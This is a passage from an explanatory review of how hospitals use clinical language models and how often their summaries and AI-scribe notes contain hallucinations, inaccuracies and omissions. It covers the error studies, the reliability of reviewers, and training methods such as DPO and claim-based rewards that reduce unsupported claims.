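# Can clinical language models be made transparent and reliable?

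## What do hospitals use language models for, and what counts as an error?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives, such as a question, an instruction or medical notes. A clinical language model is one used in patient care or its paperwork. Some are general products such as GPT, and others are models that developers have trained further on medical text. Many work inside the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital file of a patient's notes, results, orders and medications.

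US hospitals have adopted language models quickly. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI (software that produces new text or images) in 2024. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports 77% for 2025, based on a survey of 2,203 hospitals. Part of the increase is probably due to the later study also counting tools outside the electronic health record, while the earlier one covered only tools built into it. The 2025 figure for built-in tools alone was 61%, nearly double the 2024 figure.

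### The main uses

The 2025 survey, which the American Hospital Association ran between April and October of that year, asked about specific uses:

| Use | What the software produces | Share of US hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| AI scribe | A draft clinical note, from listening to the consultation | 73% |
| Clinical decision support | Suggestions about diagnosis or treatment | 54% (includes older predictive tools) |
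| Billing | Codes suggested from the patient's chart | 45% |
| Patient messages | Draft messages for the online patient portal | 42% |
| Discharge summaries | A draft account of the hospital stay | 34% |
| Nursing handover | A chart summary for the next nurse | 33% |
| Transfer of care | A chart summary for the receiving team | 26% |

A hospital that reports using a tool may use it on one ward or in every clinic, so these percentages show what share of hospitals use each tool but little about how much they use it. For example, Arnett reported in the trade magazine *24x7* that clinicians at Stanford Medicine Children's Health who received automatic drafts of replies to patients used them for about 13% of messages in paediatrics and 18% in obstetrics.

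The survey had no category for a newer use, chatting with a patient's record. A clinician types a question about one patient, and the software searches the record and writes an answer. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports 23,000 sessions with Stanford's version, ChatEHR, in the three months after its launch in September 2025. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,635 users made 80,465 requests to Duke's equivalent, Scout, over eleven months. About 40% of those requests were for a summary or synthesis, and only 16% were to retrieve a particular item. A lookup usually has one right answer, but summarising requires choosing what to leave out.

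The use of language models for decision support is harder to measure, because the 54% also includes older software that computes risk scores. Doctors also ask language models clinical questions directly. *Use of large language models by academic hospitalists* (Bressman, Auerbach and colleagues, 2026) surveyed doctors who look after inpatients at teaching hospitals and found that the main uses were questions about diagnosis (77.1%) and management (77.6%), well ahead of documentation. The most common tool was OpenEvidence, which answers medical questions from published literature. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* is a randomised trial of a more formal kind of decision support, in which software reads what a clinician has documented and raises a red alert when the model classes something as incorrect or harmful.

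Researchers have studied decision support more than any other use. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) covers 78 studies, of which 35% concerned decision support and 27% documentation and summaries. Only nine took place in real clinical settings.

### Three kinds of error, and how serious they are

A hypothetical patient who takes apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, spends a week in hospital. On day 2 the patient bleeds, and the doctors stop the apixaban. The record also lists a penicillin allergy. A language model then drafts the hospital course summary, the part of the discharge summary that describes the stay. The draft reads: "The team continued apixaban throughout the stay. Family history of stroke. Allergic to penicillin."

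The allergy is correct. The sentence about apixaban is an inaccuracy, a statement that contradicts the source. The family history is a hallucination, a statement that nothing in the source supports. The missing bleed, surely the main event of the week, is an omission, a clinically relevant fact that is in the source but not in the output.

Shah and colleagues group inaccuracies and hallucinations together as unsupported claims. Their examples are a lab value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5, and a procedure that nobody documented. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) made nearly the same distinction in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, in which emergency-medicine residents checked summaries that a 2023 version of GPT-4 had written of 100 visits. They added a useful rule for borderline cases, counting an error as a hallucination only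 if the correct value appears nowhere in the original note. One summary gave a positive result for a bedside eye-movement test that was negative in the note, which was an inaccuracy. Another included follow-up with rheumatology and neurology that the note didn't mention, which was a hallucination. A reviewer can refute an inaccuracy with a single line of the record, but has to search the whole record to refute a hallucination.

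To find omissions, someone has to start from the record and decide what belonged in the summary, and doctors can disagree about that. A checker can also split a draft into atomic claims, the smallest statements that a reader can judge true or false on their own, and look for each one in the record. This will catch the apixaban error and the family history but not the bleed, because the draft contains no claim about it. Felix Busch, a radiology researcher whom Arnett interviewed, worries more about omissions than about hallucinations because a summary that leaves out a lung nodule still reads well. The ten physicians who gave feedback on chart summaries for *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* also reported missing information more often than hallucinations.

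Errors also differ in severity, whatever their type. A major error is one that could change diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. This threshold follows *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* restates that paper's test as whether the error could affect the patient's diagnosis or management. A family doctor who reads that the apixaban continued may keep prescribing it to someone who has just bled, so the inaccuracy and the omission are both major. The error about the family history probably isn't major.

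Williams and colleagues graded harm more finely, from 0 (none) to 7 (potential for death), and the average error scored 0.57. The worst error, which scored 6, was a hallucinated diagnosis of vertigo "likely due to a stroke" in a patient with migraine. Anonymisation had left a blank in place of the diagnosis, and the model filled it in. A live record would not normally have that blank.

### Faithful to the record, or true?

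All of these definitions measure whether a draft is faithful to a source, not whether it is true. If the penicillin allergy was recorded by mistake years ago, a draft that repeats it is faithful but false. A draft can also be unfaithful but true, for example if it mentions a stroke that the patient's father did have but nobody wrote down.

Doctors routinely write statements that the patient's notes don't support. For *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical students marked unsupported statements in 100 summaries written by doctors, and the paper cautions that such statements are usually not errors. The doctor may have known something that wasn't in the notes. A language model has no knowledge of the patient beyond the notes, so there is less reason to assume its unsupported statements are true.

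A model's output can also be wrong about medicine, such as whether and when a patient should restart apixaban after a bleed. The answer to that question comes from trials and guidelines, not the patient's record. The main test of a summary is whether it is faithful to the record, and the main test of a scribe's note is whether it is faithful to the conversation. Decision support has to be both faithful to the patient's facts and right about medicine.

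Published studies often use one word, "hallucination", for these different errors. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases* defines a hallucination as a recommendation or rationale that conflicts with current guidelines or with the case data. Kim, Jeong and colleagues, in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, define it as any misleading medical content, including outdated references and incomplete reasoning. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* uses the word for a summary that changed a "moderate" narrowing of the aortic valve to a "severe" one, an error classed above as an inaccuracy.

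The raters in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* were stricter than most. The model had inferred hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver disease, from a patient's altered mental state and history of cirrhosis, both mentioned in the call. The raters marked this as a hallucination because nobody had said it, though they did not call it inaccurate. Many doctors would have drawn the same inference. A much less excusable error in the same study was reporting that a drug had been given when the referring doctor had only considered it.

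Definitions of "hallucination" also vary outside medicine. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The audit's own definition excludes any answer that openly expresses doubt. A count of hallucinations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

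### Why fluent text can be false

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Suppose the model is given the invented patient's record and told to summarise it, and the draft so far is "The team". The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. "Continued" might get 50%, "stopped" 40%, and thousands of others the rest. The software then picks either the most likely token or one chosen by a weighted random draw, and adds it to the draft. It repeats the calculation on the longer text until the model produces a token that marks the end.

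Nothing in that loop compares the finished sentence with the record. The record influences the draft only by shifting the probabilities, and habits from the training text shift them too. Both "continued" and "stopped" would be grammatical. Once "continued" is in place, later tokens have to fit it, and a sentence about a bleed no longer fits well, so the inaccuracy may contribute to the omission. Kim, Gal and colleagues describe a general pattern in which associations within the immediate text can outweigh the facts, and the model then elaborates on the error. Newer models often write out intermediate reasoning first, which may include a check against the record, but the same loop produces that check.

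The models become fluent during pretraining, the first stage of training, when they learn to predict the next word across a vast body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows regular patterns, but they can't infer someone's date of birth from a pattern.

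Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this observation into a theorem: some errors follow from pretraining even if every statement in the training text is true. They compare producing text with the apparently easier job of sorting it. Mix valid statements half and half with random plausible errors, and use the language model as the sorter, so that a statement passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

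error rate of the model's own text ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model's own output exceeds the threshold and how often real text does.

The bound follows from the two kinds of mistake the sorter can make. If it passes a false statement, the model gives that statement a fairly high probability and will sometimes produce it. If it rejects true statements, the model has given them too little probability, and in a calibrated model the missing probability must have gone to false ones. The two corrections are usually small. One is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The other, δ, is pushed towards zero by pretraining, because a model with a large δ could lower its training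 loss by a simple rescaling of its probabilities.

The sharpest result concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share that appears once matters because statisticians use it to estimate how much a sample has missed altogether. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already proved a version of this result for arbitrary facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and they found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that appear repeatedly.

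Kalai and colleagues' account of hallucination fits the invented family history well. No pattern in any training text reveals whether this patient's father had a stroke, and if the record doesn't include that information, the model can only leave the subject out, state that the information is missing, or make something up. The account fits the apixaban error less well, because the right answer was in the text the model received. Their nearest example is a letter-counting puzzle. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out step by step, reliably counted correctly. They attribute this kind of error to a poor model, and a better model can fix it. Their account doesn't cover the missing bleed, because a text can leave something out without stating anything false.

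The theorem applies to base models, meaning models straight out of pretraining, so it doesn't mean that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues note that a system never hallucinates if it answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Later training could move models closer to this behavior, although Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing.

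### What "reliable" and "transparent" would require

A system that drafts summaries like the one above would be reliable if its drafts seldom contradicted the record, added information that isn't in it or left out something a doctor needs, and if major errors were rarer still. Someone would have to measure these error rates on that task, with the model version in use. The system would also need to be able to abstain, or decline to answer, when the risk of error is too high. Decision support would have to meet all these requirements and also agree with the medical evidence.

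Measuring errors takes expertise. In April 2026, clinicians at Duke testing a discharge-summary task found that the model occasionally misread doses described in prose and added them up wrongly. Yeh and colleagues report that the output looked plausible and that only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical documentation could spot the error.

Transparency concerns what people can inspect. A clinician would need to trace each claim to the entry behind it and see which parts of the record the model received. The hospital would need to know which model and version produced the draft, and how it had performed in tests. Scout already gives each claim a citation that links to its source. But a transparent system can still be wrong. A draft could cite the admission medication list for "The team continued apixaban", and the link would open a real entry for apixaban, but one dated the day before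 the bleed.

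## How often are the outputs wrong, and why do the counts differ so much?

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a reporting checklist for studies of such summaries. Differences in model quality and task difficulty can't fully explain this range. Two research groups tested June 2023 versions of GPT-4, and one reported a rate of 1.47% while the other reported 42%.

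The lower figure comes from Asgari and colleagues (2025), who had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock consultations. They tested 18 set-ups with different prompts and processing steps, each on 25 consultations, for a total of 450 notes. Two doctors compared every note sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, and 84 of those (44%) were major. The doctors also searched the transcripts for relevant facts missing from the notes. They marked 3.45% of transcript sentences as omitted, and about 17% of these omissions were major.

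The higher figure comes from Williams and colleagues' study of 100 emergency summaries at the University of California, San Francisco. Of these, 42% had at least one hallucination, 47% had at least one omission and 10% had at least one inaccuracy. Only 33% had no errors.

GPT-4 is now an old model, so neither result applies to what hospitals use today. The most detailed count for current products comes from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which tested three commercial AI scribes and found at least one verified error in 31.3% of 565 notes. The 31.3% and the 42% are shares of documents, whereas the 1.47% is a share of sentences.

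### From sentences to notes

Suppose a note has 30 sentences, and each independently has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination. The chance that none of them contains one is 0.9853^30, or about 64%. About 36% of such notes would therefore contain at least one hallucination, which is close to the 42% that Williams and colleagues found.

In practice hallucinations cluster, which lowers the share of notes that contain one, because five errors in the same note affect only that note. One of Asgari and colleagues' set-ups, in which GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts and then wrote from the list, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations in just 25 notes. Their notes averaged 29 sentences, so if hallucinations occurred independently, 35% of notes would contain at least one. Calculating separately for that set-up and the other 17 lowers the estimate to 31%.

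Errors can also cluster within a note, for example when a wrong drug name appears in the history and again in the plan. The 191 hallucinations in 450 notes could affect at most 42% of the notes, which would happen if no note had more than one. If each affected note had three, the share would be only 14%.

An average per document avoids the problem, because it requires no assumption about clustering. Dividing each study's total by its number of documents gives:

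| Study and system | Published rate | Average per document |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues: GPT-4 (June 2023), notes on mock consultations | 1.47% of note sentences hallucinated | 0.42 hallucinated sentences |
| The same notes | 3.45% of transcript sentences omitted | 3.8 omitted sentences |
| Williams and colleagues: GPT-4 (June 2023), emergency summaries | 42% of summaries with a hallucination | 0.48 hallucinations |
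| The same summaries | 47% of summaries with an omission | 0.64 omissions |
| Fox and colleagues: three commercial scribes (June and August 2026) | 31.3% of notes with any verified error | About 0.5 distinct errors |

The two GPT-4 studies found almost the same number of hallucinations per document, although their headline rates differ nearly thirtyfold. The match is partly luck, however. Of the 48 hallucinations that Williams and colleagues list, 15 filled in text that anonymisation had removed. Many others were follow-up advice that suited the patient but was not in the note. Leaving out both kinds raises the share of error-free summaries from 33% to 47%. The studies also define hallucinations differently. About 30% of those in Asgari and colleagues' count were negations, such as a statement in the note that negated something the patient had said, and Williams and colleagues would have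 classed most of those as inaccuracies.

The omission counts differ much more, at 3.8 per note against 0.64 per summary. Asgari and colleagues' doctors went through the transcript sentence by sentence, so a fact that took three sentences to discuss may have counted three times. The emergency residents started from a doctor's note of about 800 words, which had already left out most of the conversation.

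GPT-4 made about nine omissions for every hallucination, although the rates of 3.45% and 1.47% make the ratio look closer to two to one. The omission rate is a share of the sentences in the transcript, which averaged 110, while the hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the note, which averaged only 29. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but there were still more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84).

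### What three commercial scribes got wrong

Fox and colleagues gave three scribes, which they don't name, the same 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were UK mock consultations from the collection that Asgari and colleagues had used, 45 were simulated US visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40 themselves. Two products listened to replayed audio. The third received the transcript as text and wrote two notes per consultation, in different templates. Language models then did most of the error-hunting, in four steps:

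1. Claude Opus 5 made twelve passes over every note. Eleven passes each looked for one known type of failure, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth looked for anything else. Together they proposed 13,678 possible errors.
2. The same model rated how important each one was, and the 5,898 that it rated medium or high went forward.
3. Two sceptical reviewers, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, read the full note and transcript for each candidate. Their instruction was to reject it if rejecting it was at all defensible.
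4. Where the two disagreed, which happened 812 times, GPT-5.4 decided.

About one in ten candidates remained, 618 in total, and 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one.

Some of the 618 findings are duplicates, because two passes could find the same error. A language model grouped findings that one correction could fix together, which reduced the count to about 265. Simpler matching of the descriptions gave between 352 and 529. If 265 errors were spread at random over 565 notes, about 37% of the notes would have at least one. The observed share was 31.3%, which suggests that errors cluster mildly in the same notes.

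The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medicines. One note halved a paracetamol dose. Another replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. The second-largest group was invented identities. For example, one note gave a patient whose name was inaudible the name "Gemzar", which is a brand of chemotherapy drug.

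Two of the products also recorded physical examinations for telephone calls. On one call the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, yet the note had a physical-examination section describing the rash. Such findings came from ten consultations. Other notes recorded an ECG as done when the clinician had only planned it, or listed two antibiotics as prescribed when the patient was choosing between them. In one consultation the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately switched to a wrist brace, but two products recorded the splint as applied.

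In many of these errors, the scribe added a specific detail that the consultation hadn't provided. Fox and colleagues didn't measure how often the scribes correctly marked missing details as unknown, so it isn't clear how strong this tendency is. Omissions made up 23% of the findings. The most striking kind, leaving out a working diagnosis that the clinician had told the patient, came from only one product.

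Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which candidates the panel had upheld. A physician among the authors agreed with 20 of 21 upheld findings, and a clinician from outside the study agreed with 12 of 12. But the samples also contained 13 candidates that the panel had rated important and rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. They rejected only one of the 46 items. Either nearly everything on the list was a real error, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a suspected one. Including some invented errors would have helped distinguish these explanations.

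The test conditions also limit how far the 31.3% applies to a hospital. The scribes worked without a patient record, which in a live system would often supply the name, sex and date. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the figure to 24.8%. The total also depends on the mix of consultations, which were recorded, simulated or scripted. The rate ranged from 43% of notes on the UK mock consultations to 14% on a small set that one author wrote without knowing which traps the others contained.

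The products' rates of 21%, 40% and 42% also can't be ranked fairly, because the product with the lowest rate received text instead of audio. The researchers work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI. They have no scribe to promote, but they gain if buyers worry about errors. The study has no matching count for notes that doctors wrote, so it can't show whether the scribes did better or worse than doctors.

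### The same errors under a different instruction

Fox and colleagues then measured how much their strictness had affected the result. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again. They kept the model, evidence and settings the same, but now instructed the model to uphold any candidate that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

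| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient towards candidates | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes from the same scribes can have an error rate of 28% or 97%, depending on how strict the review is. The lenient review upheld all 134 errors that the strict panel had upheld and added 889 more. The share of candidate errors upheld rose most for text under the wrong heading, from 4% to 89%, which makes sense because reviewers can easily disagree about whether misplaced text matters. The count also depended on the reviewer. Under identical strict instructions, GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 did.

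The strict figure is best read as the share of notes containing an error that is hard to dispute. It probably misses some errors that matter, since the clinicians agreed that all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw were errors. The lenient figure includes many errors that would never affect a patient, so neither figure is the true rate. A hospital deciding whether a scribe is safe needs something closer to the strict figure, but it needs the lenient one to estimate how much editing its doctors will have to do.

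Fox and colleagues point to similar results from companies testing their own products. One team cut the share of flagged notes from 35.2% to 9.1% just by treating clinically reasonable inferences as supported. The same question of whether to count an inference as an error arose with the model that inferred hepatic encephalopathy from a phone call. In another team's test, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes, while clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the same notes.

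Strict review lowers the count of omissions more than that of most other errors. Doctors can disagree about what belonged in a note, so a reviewer told to reject anything debatable will reject most omissions. The strict panel upheld 24.6% of the candidate errors from the search for fabrications but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions.

In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, ten were rejected because the supposedly missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A doctor who reads only the medication list might well count a drug as missing even if the history mentions it. Language models used as judges are also poor at detecting omissions.

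This helps to explain why omissions were only 23% of errors in Fox and colleagues' study, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers. The scribes may not have been omitting less, since 15.4% of the notes in Fox and colleagues' study had at least one omission, close to the 18% in a pilot study in which physicians checked 356 of their own AI-drafted notes.

### Asking doctors for a score instead

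Counting errors is slow, and many studies ask people to score the whole output. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang and Ko, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people judged what language models wrote about health. Panels generally had five members or fewer. Researchers commonly used five-point scales and their own scoring rules, and in five of the studies they didn't define the qualities they were scoring.

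Raters usually score clinical notes with the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which was designed for notes written by doctors. They give one to five points for each of nine qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. A 2026 comparison of 11 AI scribes, led by the Veterans Health Administration, used a modified version with ten qualities and a maximum of 50 points, HealthDay reported. Six raters scored each note without knowing who or what had written it, according to NEJM Clinician.

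Nobody can convert such a score into an error rate. On the ten-item version, a note with a fatal dosing error could get one point for accuracy and five on each of the other nine items, for a total of 46 out of 50. A rambling but entirely correct note could easily score lower.

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adapted the scale for summaries that language models write from several notes. The new version, PDSQI-9, adds one item for citations and another for stigmatising language, drops two of the old items, and emphasises hallucinations and omissions. Seven physicians used it to complete 779 evaluations, spending about ten minutes on each. GPT-4o and two smaller models wrote the summaries, some with mistakes that the researchers had told the models to include. Several of the authors worked for Epic,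 which sells electronic health record software.

They describe the agreement between raters as strong, based on an intraclass correlation of 0.867 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But that number describes the average score of a panel, and an average is steadier than any one member's score. For a panel of k raters, a standard formula recovers the reliability of a single rater:

single-rater reliability = R / (k − (k − 1) × R)

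Here R is the reliability of the raters' average score. With five raters and R = 0.867, a single rater's reliability is about 0.57. For the accuracy item alone, R was 0.791, which gives a single-rater reliability of only 0.43. Croxford and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between individual raters beyond chance. Its values are similar, at 0.575 overall and 0.394 for accuracy.

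Part of the reason is that most summaries scored four or five for accuracy, which left little variation for the raters to agree about. A hospital choosing between two decent products would face the same difficulty, so it shouldn't rely on one doctor's scores. The older PDQI-9 has done worse in at least one test. Fox and colleagues report that when raters scored 220 emergency notes twice, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.07, which is almost no relationship.

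Some studies that count errors report much higher agreement between reviewers, but raw percentages can overstate it. Williams and colleagues report that their reviewers initially agreed 95.8% of the time on inaccuracies, 93.6% on hallucinations and 91.9% on omissions. The ranking is believable, but the percentages themselves are harder to interpret, because reviewers agree automatically wherever neither sees an error. Two people who each flagged a random 5% of items would agree on about 90% of them, yet hardly ever flag the same one. Fox and colleagues report a 2026 study that corrected for chance, in which ten clinicians decided whether suspected errors in scribes' notes were genuine. Their agreement was only 0.24 out of 1. If clinicians disagree that much, an automatic checker has no settled answer to match.

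### What a quoted error rate has to state

NHS England requires organisations that adopt an AI scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions. As Fox and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify how the supplier should measure it, so two suppliers could truthfully quote figures that have nothing to do with each other. A buyer can make sense of a rate only if the supplier also states:

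- **The model version and the date.** Fox and colleagues couldn't get a version number for any of the three scribes, so they could only date the notes. A supplier has no such excuse.
- **The task and the source material.** In Croxford and colleagues' study, scores for thoroughness fell as the patient's notes got longer. A rate from short records may not hold for a patient with a thick file.
- **The errors included, and how many were major.** One supplier published a 90.2% rate for capturing information but treated only major or critical gaps as failures.
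- **The unit.** A rate per sentence needs the average number of sentences beside it, and preferably the share of documents with at least one error.
- **The reviewers and their instructions.** This includes whether they counted reasonable inferences as errors, whether a fact in the wrong section counted as missing, and how often they agreed after correcting for chance.

A hospital can also run its own test using the prompts and software that Fox and colleagues have released. The model fees for all 565 notes came to about $530. A hospital using real consultations would first need permission to send them to the companies that run the models.

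The size of the test also matters. Fox and colleagues' estimate of 27.8% came from 115 notes, so its margin ran from 20.5% to 36.6%, which is too wide to separate two products that are ten points apart. Small tests are most misleading when they find no errors. After several rounds of changes to the prompt, one of Asgari and colleagues' set-ups produced 25 notes with no major omissions. A set-up that made a major omission in 11% of its notes would still have about a 5% chance of that result.

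## Can training make a model less likely to invent or omit facts?

The error counts so far describe finished models, but developers can also change a model by training it, which adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine the probability of each next token. They can train it on summaries that doctors wrote, on corrected versions of those summaries, or on pairs of better and worse drafts, or they can let it write freely and reward the drafts that pass a check. Training on doctors' uncorrected summaries has made unsupported claims more common, but in small experiments the other three methods have cut them by between a third and a half.

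### Learning from doctors' summaries

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. To teach a model to write discharge instructions, developers pair each hospital course, x, with the instructions, y, that a doctor wrote for the patient. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the probability the model assigns to the doctor's next token, yₜ, given the source and the doctor's preceding text. The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the doctor's wording, whether or not the source supports it.

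For *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, two medical students checked 100 summaries written by doctors and found 286 unsupported claims. A model trained on such text can learn that a summary usually gives a dose at a certain point, and supply one even when the source has none. One fine-tuned model's summary included an instruction for the patient to raise their metformin, a diabetes drug, to 1000 mg twice a day, a dose that was not in the source.

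In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) measured how fine-tuning affected unsupported claims, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, and anonymised records from a Boston hospital. Clinicians who didn't know which model had written each summary found 29 unsupported claims before fine-tuning and 57 after. Invented procedures rose from 2 to 11, and invented medication details from 1 to 8. The clinicians also rated the fine-tuned model's text as more fluent, which may have made its errors harder to notice.

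Many fine-tuning studies couldn't detect this problem because they measure how closely the output matches a doctor's text. Alqahtani, Al-Barakati and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained Mistral-NeMo on 28,673 discharge summaries. Its score for word overlap with the doctors' text was 42.7% with a 587-word instruction and 16.6% with a 21-word one. But a model can raise this score by copying the doctors' undocumented claims. In *A Data-Centric Approach*, an older model trained on 80,140 summaries had the highest word overlap and GPT-4 with no examples had the lowest, but the medical students rated their quality in the opposite order.

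### Cleaning the examples first

The same paper tested whether cleaner training data would help. The researchers removed or replaced every unsupported claim in the 100 doctor-written summaries, then fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, once on the originals and once on the cleaned versions. On 20 new hospital stays, the model averaged 2.60 unsupported claims per summary after training on the originals and 1.55 after training on the cleaned versions. It omitted about as many key facts either way (3.77 and 3.73), so the drop in unsupported claims didn't come from leaving more out.

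The test was small, and the number of errors varied widely between summaries. If the two sets of 20 summaries are treated as independent samples, the drop is about 1.5 times its standard error, so chance could explain much of it. GPT-4's figure also fell, from 0.70 to 0.40, when the five examples in its prompt were clean.

However, GPT-4 with no examples made 0.45 unsupported claims per summary and missed 0.82 key facts, far fewer than either version of Llama 2. Cleaning the examples mostly undid harm they had caused. It was also slow, since each student spent 36 hours marking the 100 summaries.

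### Training on pairs of drafts

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains a model on pairs of drafts of the same document. For a source x, a preferred draft y₊ and a rejected draft y₋, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ] )

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, so each ratio measures how much more likely a draft has become. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the difference affects the loss. Developers average the loss over all their pairs. The loss falls when the preferred draft gains probability relative to the rejected one.

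For the invented patient in the first section, the preferred draft might say that the team stopped apixaban after a bleed, and the rejected draft might say that the team continued it. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training makes the preferred draft 100 times as likely and the rejected draft 100 times less likely, the loss falls to about 0.34 with β = 0.1. The loss depends only on the gap between the log ratios, so it can also fall while both drafts become less likely.

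Seethakantha and colleagues built their preference pairs without human labels. The model wrote a draft, and a program called MedCat flagged medical terms that it couldn't match to the source. The model kept revising the draft until MedCat flagged nothing more or the process reached a set limit. Each pair marked the revision as preferred over the first draft. The clinicians found 29 unsupported claims before DPO on these pairs and 15 after.

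Both this study and the cleaning experiment use "hallucination" for inventions and contradictions alike. Separating the two reveals a pattern:

| Model and training | Hallucinations (not in the source) | Inaccuracies (contradict the source) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original summaries | 49 | 3 |
| Llama 2 70B, cleaned summaries | 27 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 21 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, doctors' summaries | 50 | 7 |
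| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 7 | 8 |

Training greatly reduced the number of hallucinations but barely changed the number of inaccuracies. It would be more likely to remove the invented family history of stroke than to correct the error about apixaban. This may be because a model can learn to add less in general, but has to read each new source correctly to avoid contradicting it. The counts of inaccuracies are small, so the pattern needs confirming. However, inaccuracies fell from 8 to 1 when the untrained model revised its drafts with MedCat's help at the time of use.

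The study didn't count omissions, but the clinicians' average rating for relevance rose from 3.23 to 3.90 out of 5, which suggests that the model didn't improve by leaving out important facts. The result is surprising because MedCat detects errors poorly. In *A Data-Centric Approach*, only 3.4% of the passages it flagged in generated summaries matched errors that the experts had marked. Even its false alarms may have helped, by pushing the model towards the terms used in the source.

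### Rewarding drafts that pass a check

Reinforcement learning needs no example drafts. The model writes several versions, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way to write notes from consultations:

1. GPT-4o split each conversation into atomic claims.
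2. The model in training wrote three notes about the conversation.
3. GPT-4o split each note into claims and calculated two shares. Precision, P, is the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports. Recall, R, is the share of the conversation's claims that the note covers.
4. Each note received a reward of 10 × F1, where F1 = 2PR/(P + R).
5. Training raised the probability of notes that scored above the average of the three and lowered the probability of those below it.

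If the three notes score 8, 7 and 6, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely, and leaves the second's likelihood unchanged. Deleting every doubtful claim is a poor strategy because it lowers recall.

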